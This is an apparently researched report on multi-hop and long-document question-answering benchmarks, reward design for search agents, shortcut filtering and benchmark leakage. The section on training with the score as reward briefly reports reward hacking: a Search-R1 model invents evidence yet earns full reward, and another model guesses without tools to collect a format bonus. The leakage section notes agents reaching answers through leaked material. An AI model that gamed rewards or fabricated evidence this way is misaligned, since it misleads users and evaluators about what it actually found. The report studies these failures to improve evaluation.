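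A benchmark about whole books shaped one system's design. *Reading Between the Chapters* (2026) introduces Cross-ChapterQA, in which every question needs evidence from at least two distant sections of a book. The researchers used it to develop LadderRAG, which indexes passages, summaries and five overview cards for each book. They revised the design after studying LadderRAG's wrong answers on a development book, and two of the revisions made the answers worse. This case fits the incentive argument, though the researchers wanted a system for whole texts from the outset and built the test themselves.

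### When the score becomes the reward

The incentive is most direct when developers train a system on the score itself. Search-R1, a widely used method from 2025, trains a language model to alternate between reasoning and searching. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes its reward, which depends only on whether the final answer exactly matches the stored one. The model attempts each question several times, and each attempt earns 1 or 0. In a common version of the training, the attempts at one question are then compared:

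advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of four attempts is right, the right one has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. If all four are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Every search in a successful attempt gets the same credit, even if it found nothing useful.

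Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, found that this reward often went to answers whose marked supporting documents the model couldn't have retrieved. They sampled 9,000 training questions from the three multi-hop benchmarks and paired them with the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that most such studies search. The copy lacked supporting documents for 3,321 questions, but the model trained with Search-R1's method still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once. It answered 831 correctly on every attempt, so those questions had no effect on training. It answered the other 866, roughly a tenth of the training set, correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, so the training reinforced the correct attempts.

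Zhao and colleagues think that many of those answers were guesses from memory. Some may not have been guesses, because another Wikipedia passage could state the same fact, and a question with a shortcut needs only one of its marked documents. When they added the missing documents and retrained, exact match rose by two to six points for the four training methods, which was more than the difference between the methods.

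They also checked whether training improved search. The table gives results on 2,000 questions they hadn't used for training, with recall measured over the marked supporting documents.

| Method | What earns credit | Exact match after training | Recall before training | Recall after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Final answer only | 64.0 | 41.7 | 37.2 |
| GiGPO | Also steps, compared with similar steps in other attempts | 63.5 | 40.0 | 49.6 |
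| IGPO | Also searches that make the stored answer more probable | 66.1 | 43.6 | 43.1 |
| Tree-GRPO | Also steps, compared across attempts with a shared beginning | 59.5 | 42.6 | 39.8 |

With Search-R1's reward, the model found fewer of the supporting documents after training than before. GiGPO's model found 12 percentage points more of them than Search-R1's, but its exact-match score was half a point lower. A researcher who looked only at exact match would have no reason to prefer the model that found more evidence.

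Crediting individual steps isn't a reliable remedy, though. Only GiGPO raised recall, and Search-R1's simple reward gave the highest average exact match in three of five combinations of model and search format. The exact-match comparison is partly circular, since Search-R1 was also rewarded for exact match.

Models also earn rewards in ways the designers didn't intend. *SOAR* (2026) gives an example in which Search-R1 failed to retrieve a key fact, made up evidence for it and still reached the stored answer, which would earn full reward in training. The paper doesn't report how often this happens. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, at first included a small bonus for putting the answer in the requested format. The model learned to collect it by guessing without using tools. The developers removed the bonus and now give a positive reward only after at least two successful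 tool calls.

Other researchers keep the short answer but also reward the use of evidence. *SEEDS* (2026) credits a model for opening the right documents. For HotpotQA, these are the marked supporting documents, including a bridge document that doesn't contain the answer, and any other document earns nothing even if it contains the answer. For Natural Questions, any document containing the answer string counts as right, so the old weakness remains. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) rewards searches whose results make the stored answer more likely, and reports exact-match gains of 1.0 points for models with 3 billion parameters and 4.8 points for models with 7 billion. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) credits steps that depend on retrieved text, and reports better scores on seven benchmarks and less reasoning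 from memory.

Changing the string score is a smaller step, and the results conflict. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) objects that exact match penalizes correct answers that are worded differently. But *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) found that a model trained on exact match beat one trained on token F1 even when the test score was F1, and that training on F1 was less stable and produced longer answers. An earlier, small comparison for R1-Searcher, a method similar to Search-R1, had found the opposite.

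### Do agents trained on short answers write worse reports?

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) argue in *DR Tulu* that training on short answers "does not extend" to realistic questions that need a long, sourced report. They trained a model, also called DR Tulu, with a reward based on a checklist of criteria written for each question. One language model writes the criteria and revises them during training, and another grades the answers against them. They compared DR Tulu with other systems on four benchmarks of long answers about science, health and general topics.

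| System | Average over four long-answer benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Search-R1, 7 billion parameters | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-8B with plain RAG | 36.5 |
| WebExplorer, 8 billion parameters | 44.4 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30 billion parameters | 50.0 |
| DR Tulu before reinforcement learning | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 65.6 |

Search-R1's low score shows that an agent trained on exact match can be very poor at writing reports, but not that the reward was the cause. Search-R1 started from a different language model than DR Tulu, had not been trained on long answers, and gives no citations, so it scored zero on the citation part of one benchmark. WebExplorer and Tongyi DeepResearch were also trained mainly on short-answer questions, according to Shao and colleagues, but both scored well above Qwen3-8B with plain RAG.

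A fair test would train two copies of the same model, one with each reward, and test both on short-answer and long-answer questions. Shao and colleagues did half of this. They used only long answers for reinforcement learning, which raised DR Tulu's long-answer average by 11.7 points, and they also tested the model on short-answer questions. They didn't report the other half, which would mean training the same starting model on exact match and then testing it on reports. *QUEST* (2026) reports that open research agents often generalise poorly across types of task, but this broader observation doesn't isolate the effect of the reward either.

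Research shows that exact match can reward an answer even when the model hasn't found the evidence for it, and that it can miss large differences in how much evidence a model finds. The claim that exact match makes models worse at understanding whole texts is still an inference.

### A test of whole novels

Short answers can be enough to test holistic comprehension. *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) has models label invented backstories for characters in novels as either consistent with the book or contradicting it. In one backstory, Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, goes to India as a Jesuit and secretly studies a medical text there. No single sentence in the book settles the question, but the annotators marked the backstory as a contradiction because, in their reading, Faria never shows medical expertise and doesn't speak Hindi.

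Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, wrote the backstories. Four annotators who had read the books several times labelled 795 of them, covering 40 characters in 13 books, and spent about ten minutes on each backstory. They had to judge by the novel alone, ignoring adaptations and history, and assume that nothing else happened between the backstory and the start of the book. They labelled 434 consistent and 361 contradictory. Their agreement was substantial, with a kappa of 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

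Yu and colleagues report that 88% of the items need evidence from several parts of the book. The same share is left after removing the 94 items that a single detail contradicts. In one of those, Eustace Scrubb of *The Chronicles of Narnia* was born in London, but in the novel he was born in Cambridge. If they calculated the figure that way, it includes 164 consistent backstories with little connection to the plot. A careful reader might have to check the whole book to rule out a contradiction in those, but a system can get them right by guessing "consistent".

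The controls were meant to rule out easier ways of answering. In one, models saw no text from the book and had to rely on memory. In another, they received the 40 most relevant passages, about 20,000 tokens. OpenAI's Deep Research searched the web, where it might have found critics' analyses. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 700 of the items, which didn't improve its score. For comparison, three people who knew the books but had not labelled the data answered 100 items. F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, and random guessing would give about 50.

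| System on the 100 items | Text available | F1 | Right answers (%) | Right answers with valid reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | The book | 81.7 | 82 | 79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 65.0 | 65 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 64.3 | 69 | 43 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40 passages | 63.1 | 64 | 45 |
| Deep Research | The web | 62.5 | 63 | 51 |

The people scored about 17 points higher than the best model on F1 and 28 points higher than Deep Research on valid reasoning. With only two possible answers, a model will often be right for the wrong reason, so valid reasoning is the better measure of understanding. Scoring it required someone to read each explanation, and the researchers did this only for selected runs.

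Across all 795 items, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1, 65.1, without any text from the book. It dropped to 60.7 when given retrieved passages, while GPT-4o rose from 57.8 to 62.9. Yu and colleagues suggest that strong models rely on what they remember and make poor use of the text. Retrieval also made models quicker to find contradictions in minor details. None of the settings gave a model the complete novel, so the results show that 40 passages were not enough, but not what a model could do with the whole book. The models all date from 2025 or earlier. *Benchmarking Narrative Comprehension in Long-Context Large Language Models*, a later conference abstract by Li, a member of the team, repeats these results and still gives Gemini 2.5 Pro as the best model.

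### Scoring linked questions together

PRELUDE averages over single items, although it has about 20 items per character and 61 per book. Researchers could score these in groups instead, as some reading tests already do with smaller groups. Gardner and colleagues recommend minimal pairs, in which a writer changes a question just enough to change its answer, for example from "Which city would have more trees?" to "Which city would have fewer trees?" A system that relies on a shortcut, such as choosing the city named first, will probably give the same answer to both and get one wrong. The sufficiency test by Trivedi and colleagues applies the same principle to three versions of a question, and MuSiQue also has a paired version.

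NoCha, a benchmark that Karpinska and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests models on whole novels with pairs of claims, one true and one false, about the same part of the story. A model earns credit only if it judges both correctly. A model that always answers "true" gets half the claims right but none of the pairs, and random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs. *PonsRAG* (2026) describes the public part as 126 claims about four classic novels. *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025) uses the public part to test a retrieval system and scores it by pairs. Pair scoring reduces the credit for guessing, but a model can still answer from memory. Yu and colleagues report that language models have largely mastered the public part, probably because the books and discussions of them are in the training data.

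Pairs show whether a system is consistent about one point. Testing whether it understands a whole document would take a larger group of varied questions, and an all-or-nothing score becomes harder to pass as the group grows. The people in the PRELUDE study were right 82% of the time. If their errors fell at random, they would get all 20 items about a character right only about 2% of the time. Mistakes in the stored answers also cause failures. If 5% of those answers are wrong, a perfect system would fail about 40% of groups of ten.

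Linked questions also provide less statistical information than the same number of unrelated ones. If a system's results on questions about the same document tend to agree, with a correlation of ρ, then N questions in groups of m are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. System A's results are perfectly correlated within each document, so its 100 questions are worth only ten, and the margin of error on its 70% is about 28 points. A benchmark scored by document therefore needs many documents, each with carefully checked questions, which makes it much more expensive than a pool of unrelated ones. Once the questions exist, a tester can report the ordinary average, the share of documents fully answered, and the share answered above a lower threshold from the same run.

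## Can short-answer questions be written so that every step is needed?

Short answers alone don't let a system skip steps. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) attributes shortcuts to how people choose the questions and the paragraphs supplied with them. A benchmark maker can choose both more carefully and still keep the answers to a few words. Trivedi's team, which had earlier designed the DiRe probe for disconnected reasoning, built a benchmark to show how.

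### Why longer chains can favour the shortcut

Suppose a question has k steps, a system gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent. If the system takes every step, it reaches the final answer with probability at most pᵏ. It could instead answer the last step directly, without the results of the earlier ones, and succeed with probability r. Because the system then answers only one sub-question, r does not depend on k.

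If p = 0.9 and r = 0.7, the full route succeeds 81% of the time with two steps, 72.9% with three and 65.6% with four. The shortcut succeeds 70% of the time at every length, so at four steps it is more likely to succeed than the full route. Adding steps to a question can therefore make it a worse test of reasoning, unless the writer also lowers r. If r were 0.3, the full route would remain more likely to succeed for chains of up to eleven steps.

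One HotpotQA question with an r close to 1 asks which satirical novel the author of "Armageddon in Retrospect" is best known for. A system is meant to identify the author, Kurt Vonnegut, first, but it can skip that step because the paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel. Trivedi and colleagues contrast this with a question whose paragraphs mention three people, each best known for a novel, so a system has to know which author the question means.

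### How the MuSiQue pipeline works

The researchers turned this into a test that they could run automatically, the MuSiQue condition. It uses a strong question-answering model M, the paragraphs C supplied with the question, and the answer aᵢ to each sub-question qᵢ. A question passes if

M(qᵢ with aⱼ blanked out; C) ≠ aᵢ for every sub-question qᵢ that depends on an earlier qⱼ

M(qᵢ; no text) ≠ aᵢ for every sub-question qᵢ

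The model must fail on a step when it lacks the previous step's result, and it must fail on every step when it has nothing to read. For example, the researchers applied these conditions to the dataset question "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

1. They collected single-step questions from five datasets based on Wikipedia, including SQuAD and Natural Questions. They dropped a question if none of five trained models got even one word of the stored answer, since the answer was then probably wrong.
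2. They looked for pairs in which the answer to one question is a named entity in the other. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, so it links to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?", whose answer is Hifikepunye Pohamba.
3. They filtered the pairs for shortcuts. Two models received "Who succeeded ___?" with the right paragraph and nine distractors, and the pair survived only if the models mostly failed. The models also tried the opening question without any text.
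4. They joined surviving pairs into chains and branching structures of up to four steps. In one chain, Billy Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and the currency there is the pound sterling.
5. They divided the questions so that the training set shares no sub-question, intermediate answer or supporting paragraph with the test set.
6. They gave each question 20 paragraphs. The distractors came from the supporting paragraphs of other single-step questions, so they look like paragraphs that hold an answer.
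7. They paid 17 crowd workers to rewrite each chain as one natural question. The workers also checked that linked names referred to the same thing, and rejected about 8% of the links.

The filter in step 3 kept 74.5% of the opening questions but only 26.5% of the follow-up sub-questions. The models could usually answer the second question of a pair without knowing the answer to the first. The finished dataset has 24,814 questions, of which 68% have two steps, 24% three and 8% four.

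The filter tests only "Who succeeded ___?", but the finished question also mentions Namibia. If the paragraph on Pohamba describes him as Namibia's second president, a reader can answer from that paragraph alone. The filter also uses only the model chosen as M. When the researchers repeated it on the validation questions, using models trained on the finished dataset, 79.0% of the follow-up sub-questions passed, so about a fifth still had a shortcut that a trained model could find.

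### What the filters achieved

Trivedi and colleagues trained models on 20,000 questions from each of three datasets and had the same crowd workers answer 125 questions from each. The table gives answer F1. The human score uses the most common of three people's answers.

| Who or what answered | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
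| Model that sees the paragraphs but not the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Model that sees the question but no paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| DiRe score | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

A one-paragraph model scores about 30 points lower on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, although the answers are still names, dates and numbers. This is the best evidence that HotpotQA's problem is its questions and distractors, not the length of its answers. People score only about six points lower on MuSiQue, so its questions are still answerable. The best model scored 49.8 on MuSiQue, 28 points below people, while the gap on 2WikiMultiHopQA was about three points.

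The DiRe scores are less encouraging. A model that selects relevant paragraphs and then answers from them scored 47.3 on MuSiQue and 79.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and by the DiRe measure, disconnected reasoning could account for about 80% of its score on both. A model can earn far fewer points on MuSiQue without joining facts, but the share of its points that require joining them is no higher than on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

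Scores by chain length fit the pᵏ argument fairly well. One model, which splits the question into sub-questions and answers them in order, scored 57.9 on two-step questions, 47.9 on three-step questions and 28.1 on four-step questions. If F1 is treated as a probability, the two-step score implies a p of 0.76, which predicts 44 for three steps and 34 for four. A model that read everything at once scored about 42 at every length. A system that answered only the last step would also score about the same at every length, but the flat score doesn't prove that the model did this.

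The researchers also rebuilt the dataset without some of its safeguards, which shows how much each one contributes.

| Version of MuSiQue | Reads one paragraph | Sees no question | Reads everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 32.0 | 3.4 | 42.3 |
| Distractors from all of Wikipedia | 41.7 | 12.4 | 50.3 |
| No shortcut filter | 59.2 | 8.6 | 60.6 |
| Ordinary random split into training and test sets | 85.1 | 69.5 | 87.3 |

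Without the filter, a model that reads all the paragraphs scores only 1.4 points higher than one that reads a single paragraph, so joining single-step questions into chains is not enough to test reasoning. The split between training and test sets has the largest effect. When the same single-step questions appear in both, a model can score 69.5 without seeing the question.

That safeguard works only for systems trained on the benchmark. A general-purpose model may have already learned the underlying Wikipedia facts, in which case the second half of the MuSiQue condition no longer holds. The filter used Longformer, a model from 2020, whereas GPT-5 answered a quarter of a MuSiQue sample without being given any text. Rerunning the filter with a current model would remove more questions, but how many is unknown.

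Some of the finished questions are also awkward. One asks when the people who captured Malakoff came to the region where Philipsburg is located. The answer is 1625, when the French arrived in the Caribbean. Few people would ask for a fact this way, so a high score on such questions might be weak evidence of how well a system handles ordinary requests.

### Pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions

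A stricter version, MuSiQue-Full, includes every question twice. For one copy, the researchers picked a sub-question at random and made sure that its answer appeared in none of the 20 paragraphs. The scoring follows the team's earlier sufficiency test for HotpotQA, but with two versions of each question instead of three. A system scores zero on the pair if it mislabels either version as answerable or unanswerable.

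On the test set, pairing cut the one-paragraph model's score from 35.7 to 2.3. The best multi-hop model, which could read everything, fell from 52.3 to 34.8, keeping about two thirds of its score.

One of the researchers checked 50 of these items by hand and agreed with the stored label on 45. If the other five were labelling errors, up to a fifth of the pairs could contain a mislabelled item, which would limit the score of even a perfect system. The pairs also lose their purpose in the usual retrieval test, where researchers pool the paragraphs from 1,000 questions, because a paragraph withheld from one question is likely to be in the pool as part of another.

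### Generating the steps from a database

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* describes how 2WikiMultiHopQA controls the steps in its questions by fitting linked facts from the database Wikidata into handwritten templates. For example, Wikidata records that Summit Entertainment distributed the film "La La Land" and that Bernd Eichinger founded Summit Entertainment. A template combines these facts into the question "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?"

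The dataset's makers kept a question linking a film to a company and the company to its founder only if the film's paragraph named the company but not the founder, and the company's paragraph named the founder. They also wrote 28 logical rules for combining relations. For example, a father's father is a grandfather, so asking who was the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl of Exeter takes two steps but mentions only one relation. For comparison questions, they discarded the templates that Min and colleagues had shown to need only one paragraph. The distractor paragraphs describe the same types of entity as the supporting paragraphs.

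As a last safeguard, the makers ran a one-paragraph model on all 192,606 questions. They put the 154,878 it solved, about 80%, into the training set and drew the development and test questions from the rest.

Even so, Trivedi and colleagues' one-paragraph model scored 60.1 on the development questions. Guessing accounts for some of this, since 31.2% of the dataset's answers are "yes" or "no". A larger problem is that a model that was not given the question scored 50.1 and identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 92.0. The supporting paragraphs probably stand out because they are related to each other, as a film is to its director, while the distractors are not. With the full training set, the model given the full input reached 87.7, above the human score of 83.2.

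The rules of 2WikiMultiHopQA guarantee that the evidence lies in separate paragraphs, but they don't test whether the last step has a unique answer without the first, as MuSiQue does with its blanked-out questions. The templates also depend on Wikidata facts matching the Wikipedia articles. The dataset's creators sampled 100 training questions and found eight in which the Wikipedia text did not support the Wikidata fact.

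### Measuring search and reasoning separately

A wrong answer to a long chain can come from bad reasoning or from a passage that the retriever never found. GRADE, the framework by Lee and colleagues, gives every question two difficulty ratings so that a tester can tell these apart. The rating for reasoning is the number of steps, from two to five. The rating for retrieval depends on how little the question resembles the passages it needs:

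retrieval difficulty = 1 − (lowest similarity between the question and any needed passage)

Lee and colleagues measure similarity as a neural retriever does, and use the lowest value because missing a single passage can break the chain. They sort the questions into four groups by retrieval difficulty and cross these with the four chain lengths, which gives 16 cells, each with its own error rate.

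The researchers made the questions from news articles published between July 2024 and April 2025, after the tested models' training data ended. A language model rewrote factual sentences as standalone claims, and the researchers used these claims to build a network of entities and relations. They then drew paths through the network and wrote a question for each path, with the entity at the end as the answer. After a check for ambiguity, about 200 questions remained for each chain length.

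Lee and colleagues report that error rates correlate strongly with their difficulty ratings, but the results by number of steps are uneven. In health news, the performance of o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, did not steadily improve or decline between two steps and five. An average cell has only about 50 questions, which could explain some of the unevenness.

The two ratings are also not independent, although Lee and colleagues call them orthogonal. A longer chain usually needs more passages, and adding passages can lower the minimum similarity but never raise it, so questions with longer chains will tend to get a higher retrieval rating too. GRADE also has no equivalent of the MuSiQue filter, so its step count is the length of the path behind a question, which may be more steps than a system needs to answer it.

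### Questions that are hard to search and easy to check

The question writers for OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025) started with an obscure answer and described it through clues that are hard to search for. In an invented example, a question describes a novelist by school, former job, minor prize and first publisher, and asks for the name. Thousands of people fit each clue, but anyone with a candidate can check all four in minutes, and the answer is still short.

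According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), human trainers wrote the benchmark's 1,266 questions on subjects from entertainment to geography, and confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent could not solve them. Because running all the questions is expensive, the paper introduces a subset of 120, half for developing a system and half for testing it. A score of 50% on the 60 test questions has a margin of error of about 13 points.

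A question made of parallel clues doesn't force a solver to follow a set path. The solver can start from any clue, skip some, and stop as soon as one candidate fits, whereas each step in a MuSiQue chain supplies a name that the next one needs. Extra clues also let a solver catch a mistake made on another clue, while one mistake in a chain ruins the answer. This fits Shen and colleagues' observation that models gather the most distinctive clues and eliminate candidates.

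*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean benchmark of the same type, classifies 160 of its 300 verified questions as multi-hop. The other 140 ask the solver to find an answer that fits several independent clues. The MuSiQue condition doesn't apply to these, since no clue depends on another.

### What BrowseComp measures

BrowseComp came with questions and answers but no record of the supporting web pages, so nobody could say which evidence a system should have found. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) reconstructed this record in *BrowseComp-Plus*. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find a page supporting every clue. After removing failures and pages they could not download, they had 1,005 questions. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking that the pages supported each clue and that the clues together gave the answer, and 830 questions passed. The benchmark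 may be easier than the original because it leaves out questions for which neither o3 nor the students found enough evidence.

The fixed collection has 100,195 documents. On average, a question has 6.1 evidence documents and 76 distractors from Google searches on parts of the question. Because every system searches the same documents, a tester can change the retriever or the model separately. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

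| Model | BM25 search | Neural search (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) | Given all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 83.3 |

Most of the difficulty lies in finding the evidence. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that is not a reasoning model, scored 93.5% when given the right documents. The score is high partly because the students had kept only questions that the documents can answer, and the model saw no distractors in this test. Still, a benchmark with scores this high once the evidence is supplied is a poor measure of how well a system joins facts.

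The search is difficult, as intended, because a single query almost never retrieves a passage that reveals the answer. With the full question as the query, BM25 found only 1.2% of the evidence documents in its top five results, and the neural retriever found 14.5%. The simplest shortcut described in this report therefore rarely works. GPT-5 averaged more than 20 searches per question, while Qwen3-32B made about one.

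Chen and colleagues also tested whether the collection was large enough by adding nearly ten million web documents. Qwen3-32B's accuracy with neural search fell from 10.4% to 7.1%, but the ranking of the retrievers stayed the same. In this test, they ran the full agents with only two weak models.

Later versions verify the evidence more thoroughly. *RIVO* (2026) extends the collection to 130,401 documents and keeps only questions for which four doctoral students confirmed a path of evidence to the answer. *CORE* (2026) describes a version that moves the questions to a separate web collection of 553 million documents. It keeps a question only if an automatic check, an independent agent and a human reviewer all find support for every hop.

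These checks establish that evidence exists for every hop, but not that a solver needs every hop. A question with five well-supported clues may be solvable from two. To test for that, a benchmark maker could delete one clue at a time and see whether systems still find the answer, just as MuSiQue blanks out an earlier answer.

### Leaked answers and the newest scores

A system that searches the live web can also find the benchmark. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that papers, leaderboards and logs increasingly expose BrowseComp's questions and answers. It introduces BrowseComp-Wikipedia, a new set of similar questions that a system must answer using only Wikipedia. This prevents the system from finding a leaked answer on the web, but it could still answer from memory of the article.

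The best figures on leaks in BrowseComp come from Anthropic's corrections to its own scores. Anthropic found 11 answers that Claude Opus 4.6, working as a group of agents, had reached by unintended means. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, the model still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also found 11 such answers for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got only five right on the rerun, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. These corrections cover only the leaks that Anthropic detected.

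Leaks can be much more common elsewhere. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an open research agent on six medical benchmarks. For nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions, the agent came across a page with the answer, and it then answered 97.5% of those questions correctly. On the newest and hardest set, a part of Humanity's Last Exam, it came across such pages for only three of 149 questions. The researchers estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. This estimate is rough because they compared questions with and without leaks and assumed that both groups were equally difficult.

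It is harder to rule out that models answer from memory. Qwen3-32B scored 3.5% with BM25, which suggests that it had memorised very few of the answers, but it dates from 2025. Stronger models have since had more time to learn from pages that discuss the benchmark.

The newest scores are in OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5% on BrowseComp, Claude Opus 5 90.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol 90.4% and Claude Fable 5 87.4%. An earlier table in R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as several agents working together. Neither table includes closed-book scores.

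About a year and a half ago, the available models could not solve the benchmark's questions. The best models now solve most of them, so the benchmark no longer separates those models well. With 1,266 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the gaps of 0.4 and 0.7 points between the top three in OpenAI's table are too small to rank them. Those gaps are also about the size of Anthropic's corrections for leaks. Small models are still far behind. *CAFE* (2026) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters matched the stored answer on 4.4% of BrowseComp-Plus questions before training and 7.7% after it.

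## What do questions with evidence spread over many documents test?

Even a BrowseComp question has a single name as its answer, so a system can stop searching as soon as one candidate fits. It usually can't do this when a question asks for a list, a count or a ranking. *QAMPARI* (Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking who directed the movies that Eric Newman produced. One Wikipedia passage names Zack Snyder as the director of "Dawn of the Dead", another names José Padilha as the director of "RoboCop", and a third names Ariel Schulman as a co-director of "Project Power". Each name is as short as a HotpotQA answer, but none of these passages has the whole list.

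To count the directors, a system would have to find them all and notice when two passages name the same person. To rank them by age, it would need every birth date, since a director whose date it missed could be the oldest. A retriever that returns a fixed number of passages also limits how many items the system can find. If it returns 20 passages and each supports one item, the model can't learn of a twenty-first from them.

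Sometimes another source has already collected the evidence. A system can then copy the list or the total from one page, and the question becomes an ordinary look-up.

### Scoring a set of answers

The usual scores for lists are precision, recall and F1, calculated over whole answers instead of words. If S is the set of items in the reply and G is the stored set, then

precision = |S ∩ G| / |S|

recall = |S ∩ G| / |G|

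and F1 = 2PR / (P + R), as before. Suppose the stored list has 10 items, and a system finds 4 of them and adds 1 wrong one. Precision is 4/5, recall is 4/10, and F1 is (2 × 0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.53. The table compares this with other replies to the same question.

| Reply | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 4 right, 1 wrong | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
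| 10 right, 10 wrong | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 10 right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A system that finds one correct entity and stops gets an F1 of 0.18, though it would often get full marks on a short-answer benchmark. But F1 is lenient towards guessing, since a reply in which half the items are wrong can score higher than a shorter, more careful one.

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) sorts replies into four classes: fully correct, fully incorrect, partially correct, and correct with extra items. The last class covers hedging, such as listing Pluto with the eight planets.

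### QAMPARI and later models

Amouyal and colleagues generated most of their questions from Wikidata. They chose 135 relations, such as receiving an award, and combined them with entities to get questions with at least five answers. For each answer, they looked for a supporting sentence in Wikipedia and used a language model to check that the sentence implied the fact. They kept a question only if at least 80% of its answers passed. Some questions join two conditions, such as movies that one person produced and another directed, and others come from Wikipedia tables. Crowd workers then checked the answers to the development and test questions and reworded these questions in natural English. The 1,000 development and 1,000 test questions have a mean of 13 answers and a median of 7.

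The system with the highest F1, 32.8, used the neural retriever DPR and read up to 200 passages one at a time. It wrote one answer or "Not Relevant" for each passage, then pooled the answers. It returned at least 80% of the stored answers for only 15.7% of the test questions. A version with BM25 did so for 31.2%, the highest share of any system, but its F1 was slightly lower, at 30.5, because most of its answers were wrong.

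Neither system could combine information from different passages. A model that read 50 passages together reached an F1 of only 29.7, but it also read fewer passages than the two systems did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining them. Still, the result suggests that covering many passages mattered more on this benchmark than combining their information.

The stored answer lists are incomplete. One of the researchers spent up to 12 minutes on each of 200 test questions looking for more correct answers and found some for 70% of them, about three per question. Scoring against the longer lists raised every system's precision but did not change their ranking. In the worked example, if the one item marked wrong belonged on the list, the true F1 would be 0.63, not 0.53.

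Later models do better on similar questions. Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *MoNaCo*, asked GPT-4o 8,549 list questions without giving it any documents. Its overall F1 was 64.5. That is not directly comparable with 32.8, because the questions differ, half of the lists have five answers or fewer, and the scoring gave credit for partly matching names. The results by length of list are more informative:

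| Stored answers | Questions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | 4,812 | 68.9 | 61.1 |
| 11–20 | 1,064 | 73.1 | 61.7 |
| 21–100 | 1,206 | 80.1 | 53.5 |
| 101–500 | 137 | 79.8 | 27.6 |
| More than 500 | 18 | 80.8 | 2.5 |

Most of the items GPT-4o listed were correct at every list length, but it left out more and more as the lists grew. Some of these omissions are probably because it stopped writing long before the end of the list, not because it lacked the facts.

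### Questions that need dozens of pages

Those list questions are intermediate steps in MoNaCo, a benchmark of 1,315 longer questions. One is whether left-wing parties in Europe are more likely than right-wing ones to have a woman as leader, and answering it takes 719 Wikipedia pages. To get realistic questions, Wolfson and colleagues had crowd workers write them for imagined readers such as a history professor or an amateur chef.

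Other workers split each question into steps, such as listing the parties and then finding each one's leader. A program turned the steps into small questions, each answerable from a single page, passed the answers from one step to the next, and did the counting and comparing. This produced an annotated chain of reasoning for every question, with about 90,000 intermediate answers in all. A question needs 43.3 pages on average, but the median is 12, so a minority of very broad questions raises the average.

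Without any documents, the best of 15 models was OpenAI's o3, with an F1 of 61.2 and a perfect score on 38.7% of the questions. GPT-5 scored 60.1. Wolfson and colleagues also tested two older models with documents:

| Documents supplied | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| Top 20 from a BM25 search | 37.3 | 35.1 |
| All the supporting evidence | 58.7 | 58.8 |

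Ordinary retrieval lowered both scores by about 12 points, although the prompt told the models to ignore irrelevant documents. Twenty retrieved documents can't cover a question that needs 43 pages, and the models may have treated the few items they saw as the whole list. Even with all the evidence, the models scored only about ten points higher than when they answered from memory. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in reading and combining many facts rather than finding them.

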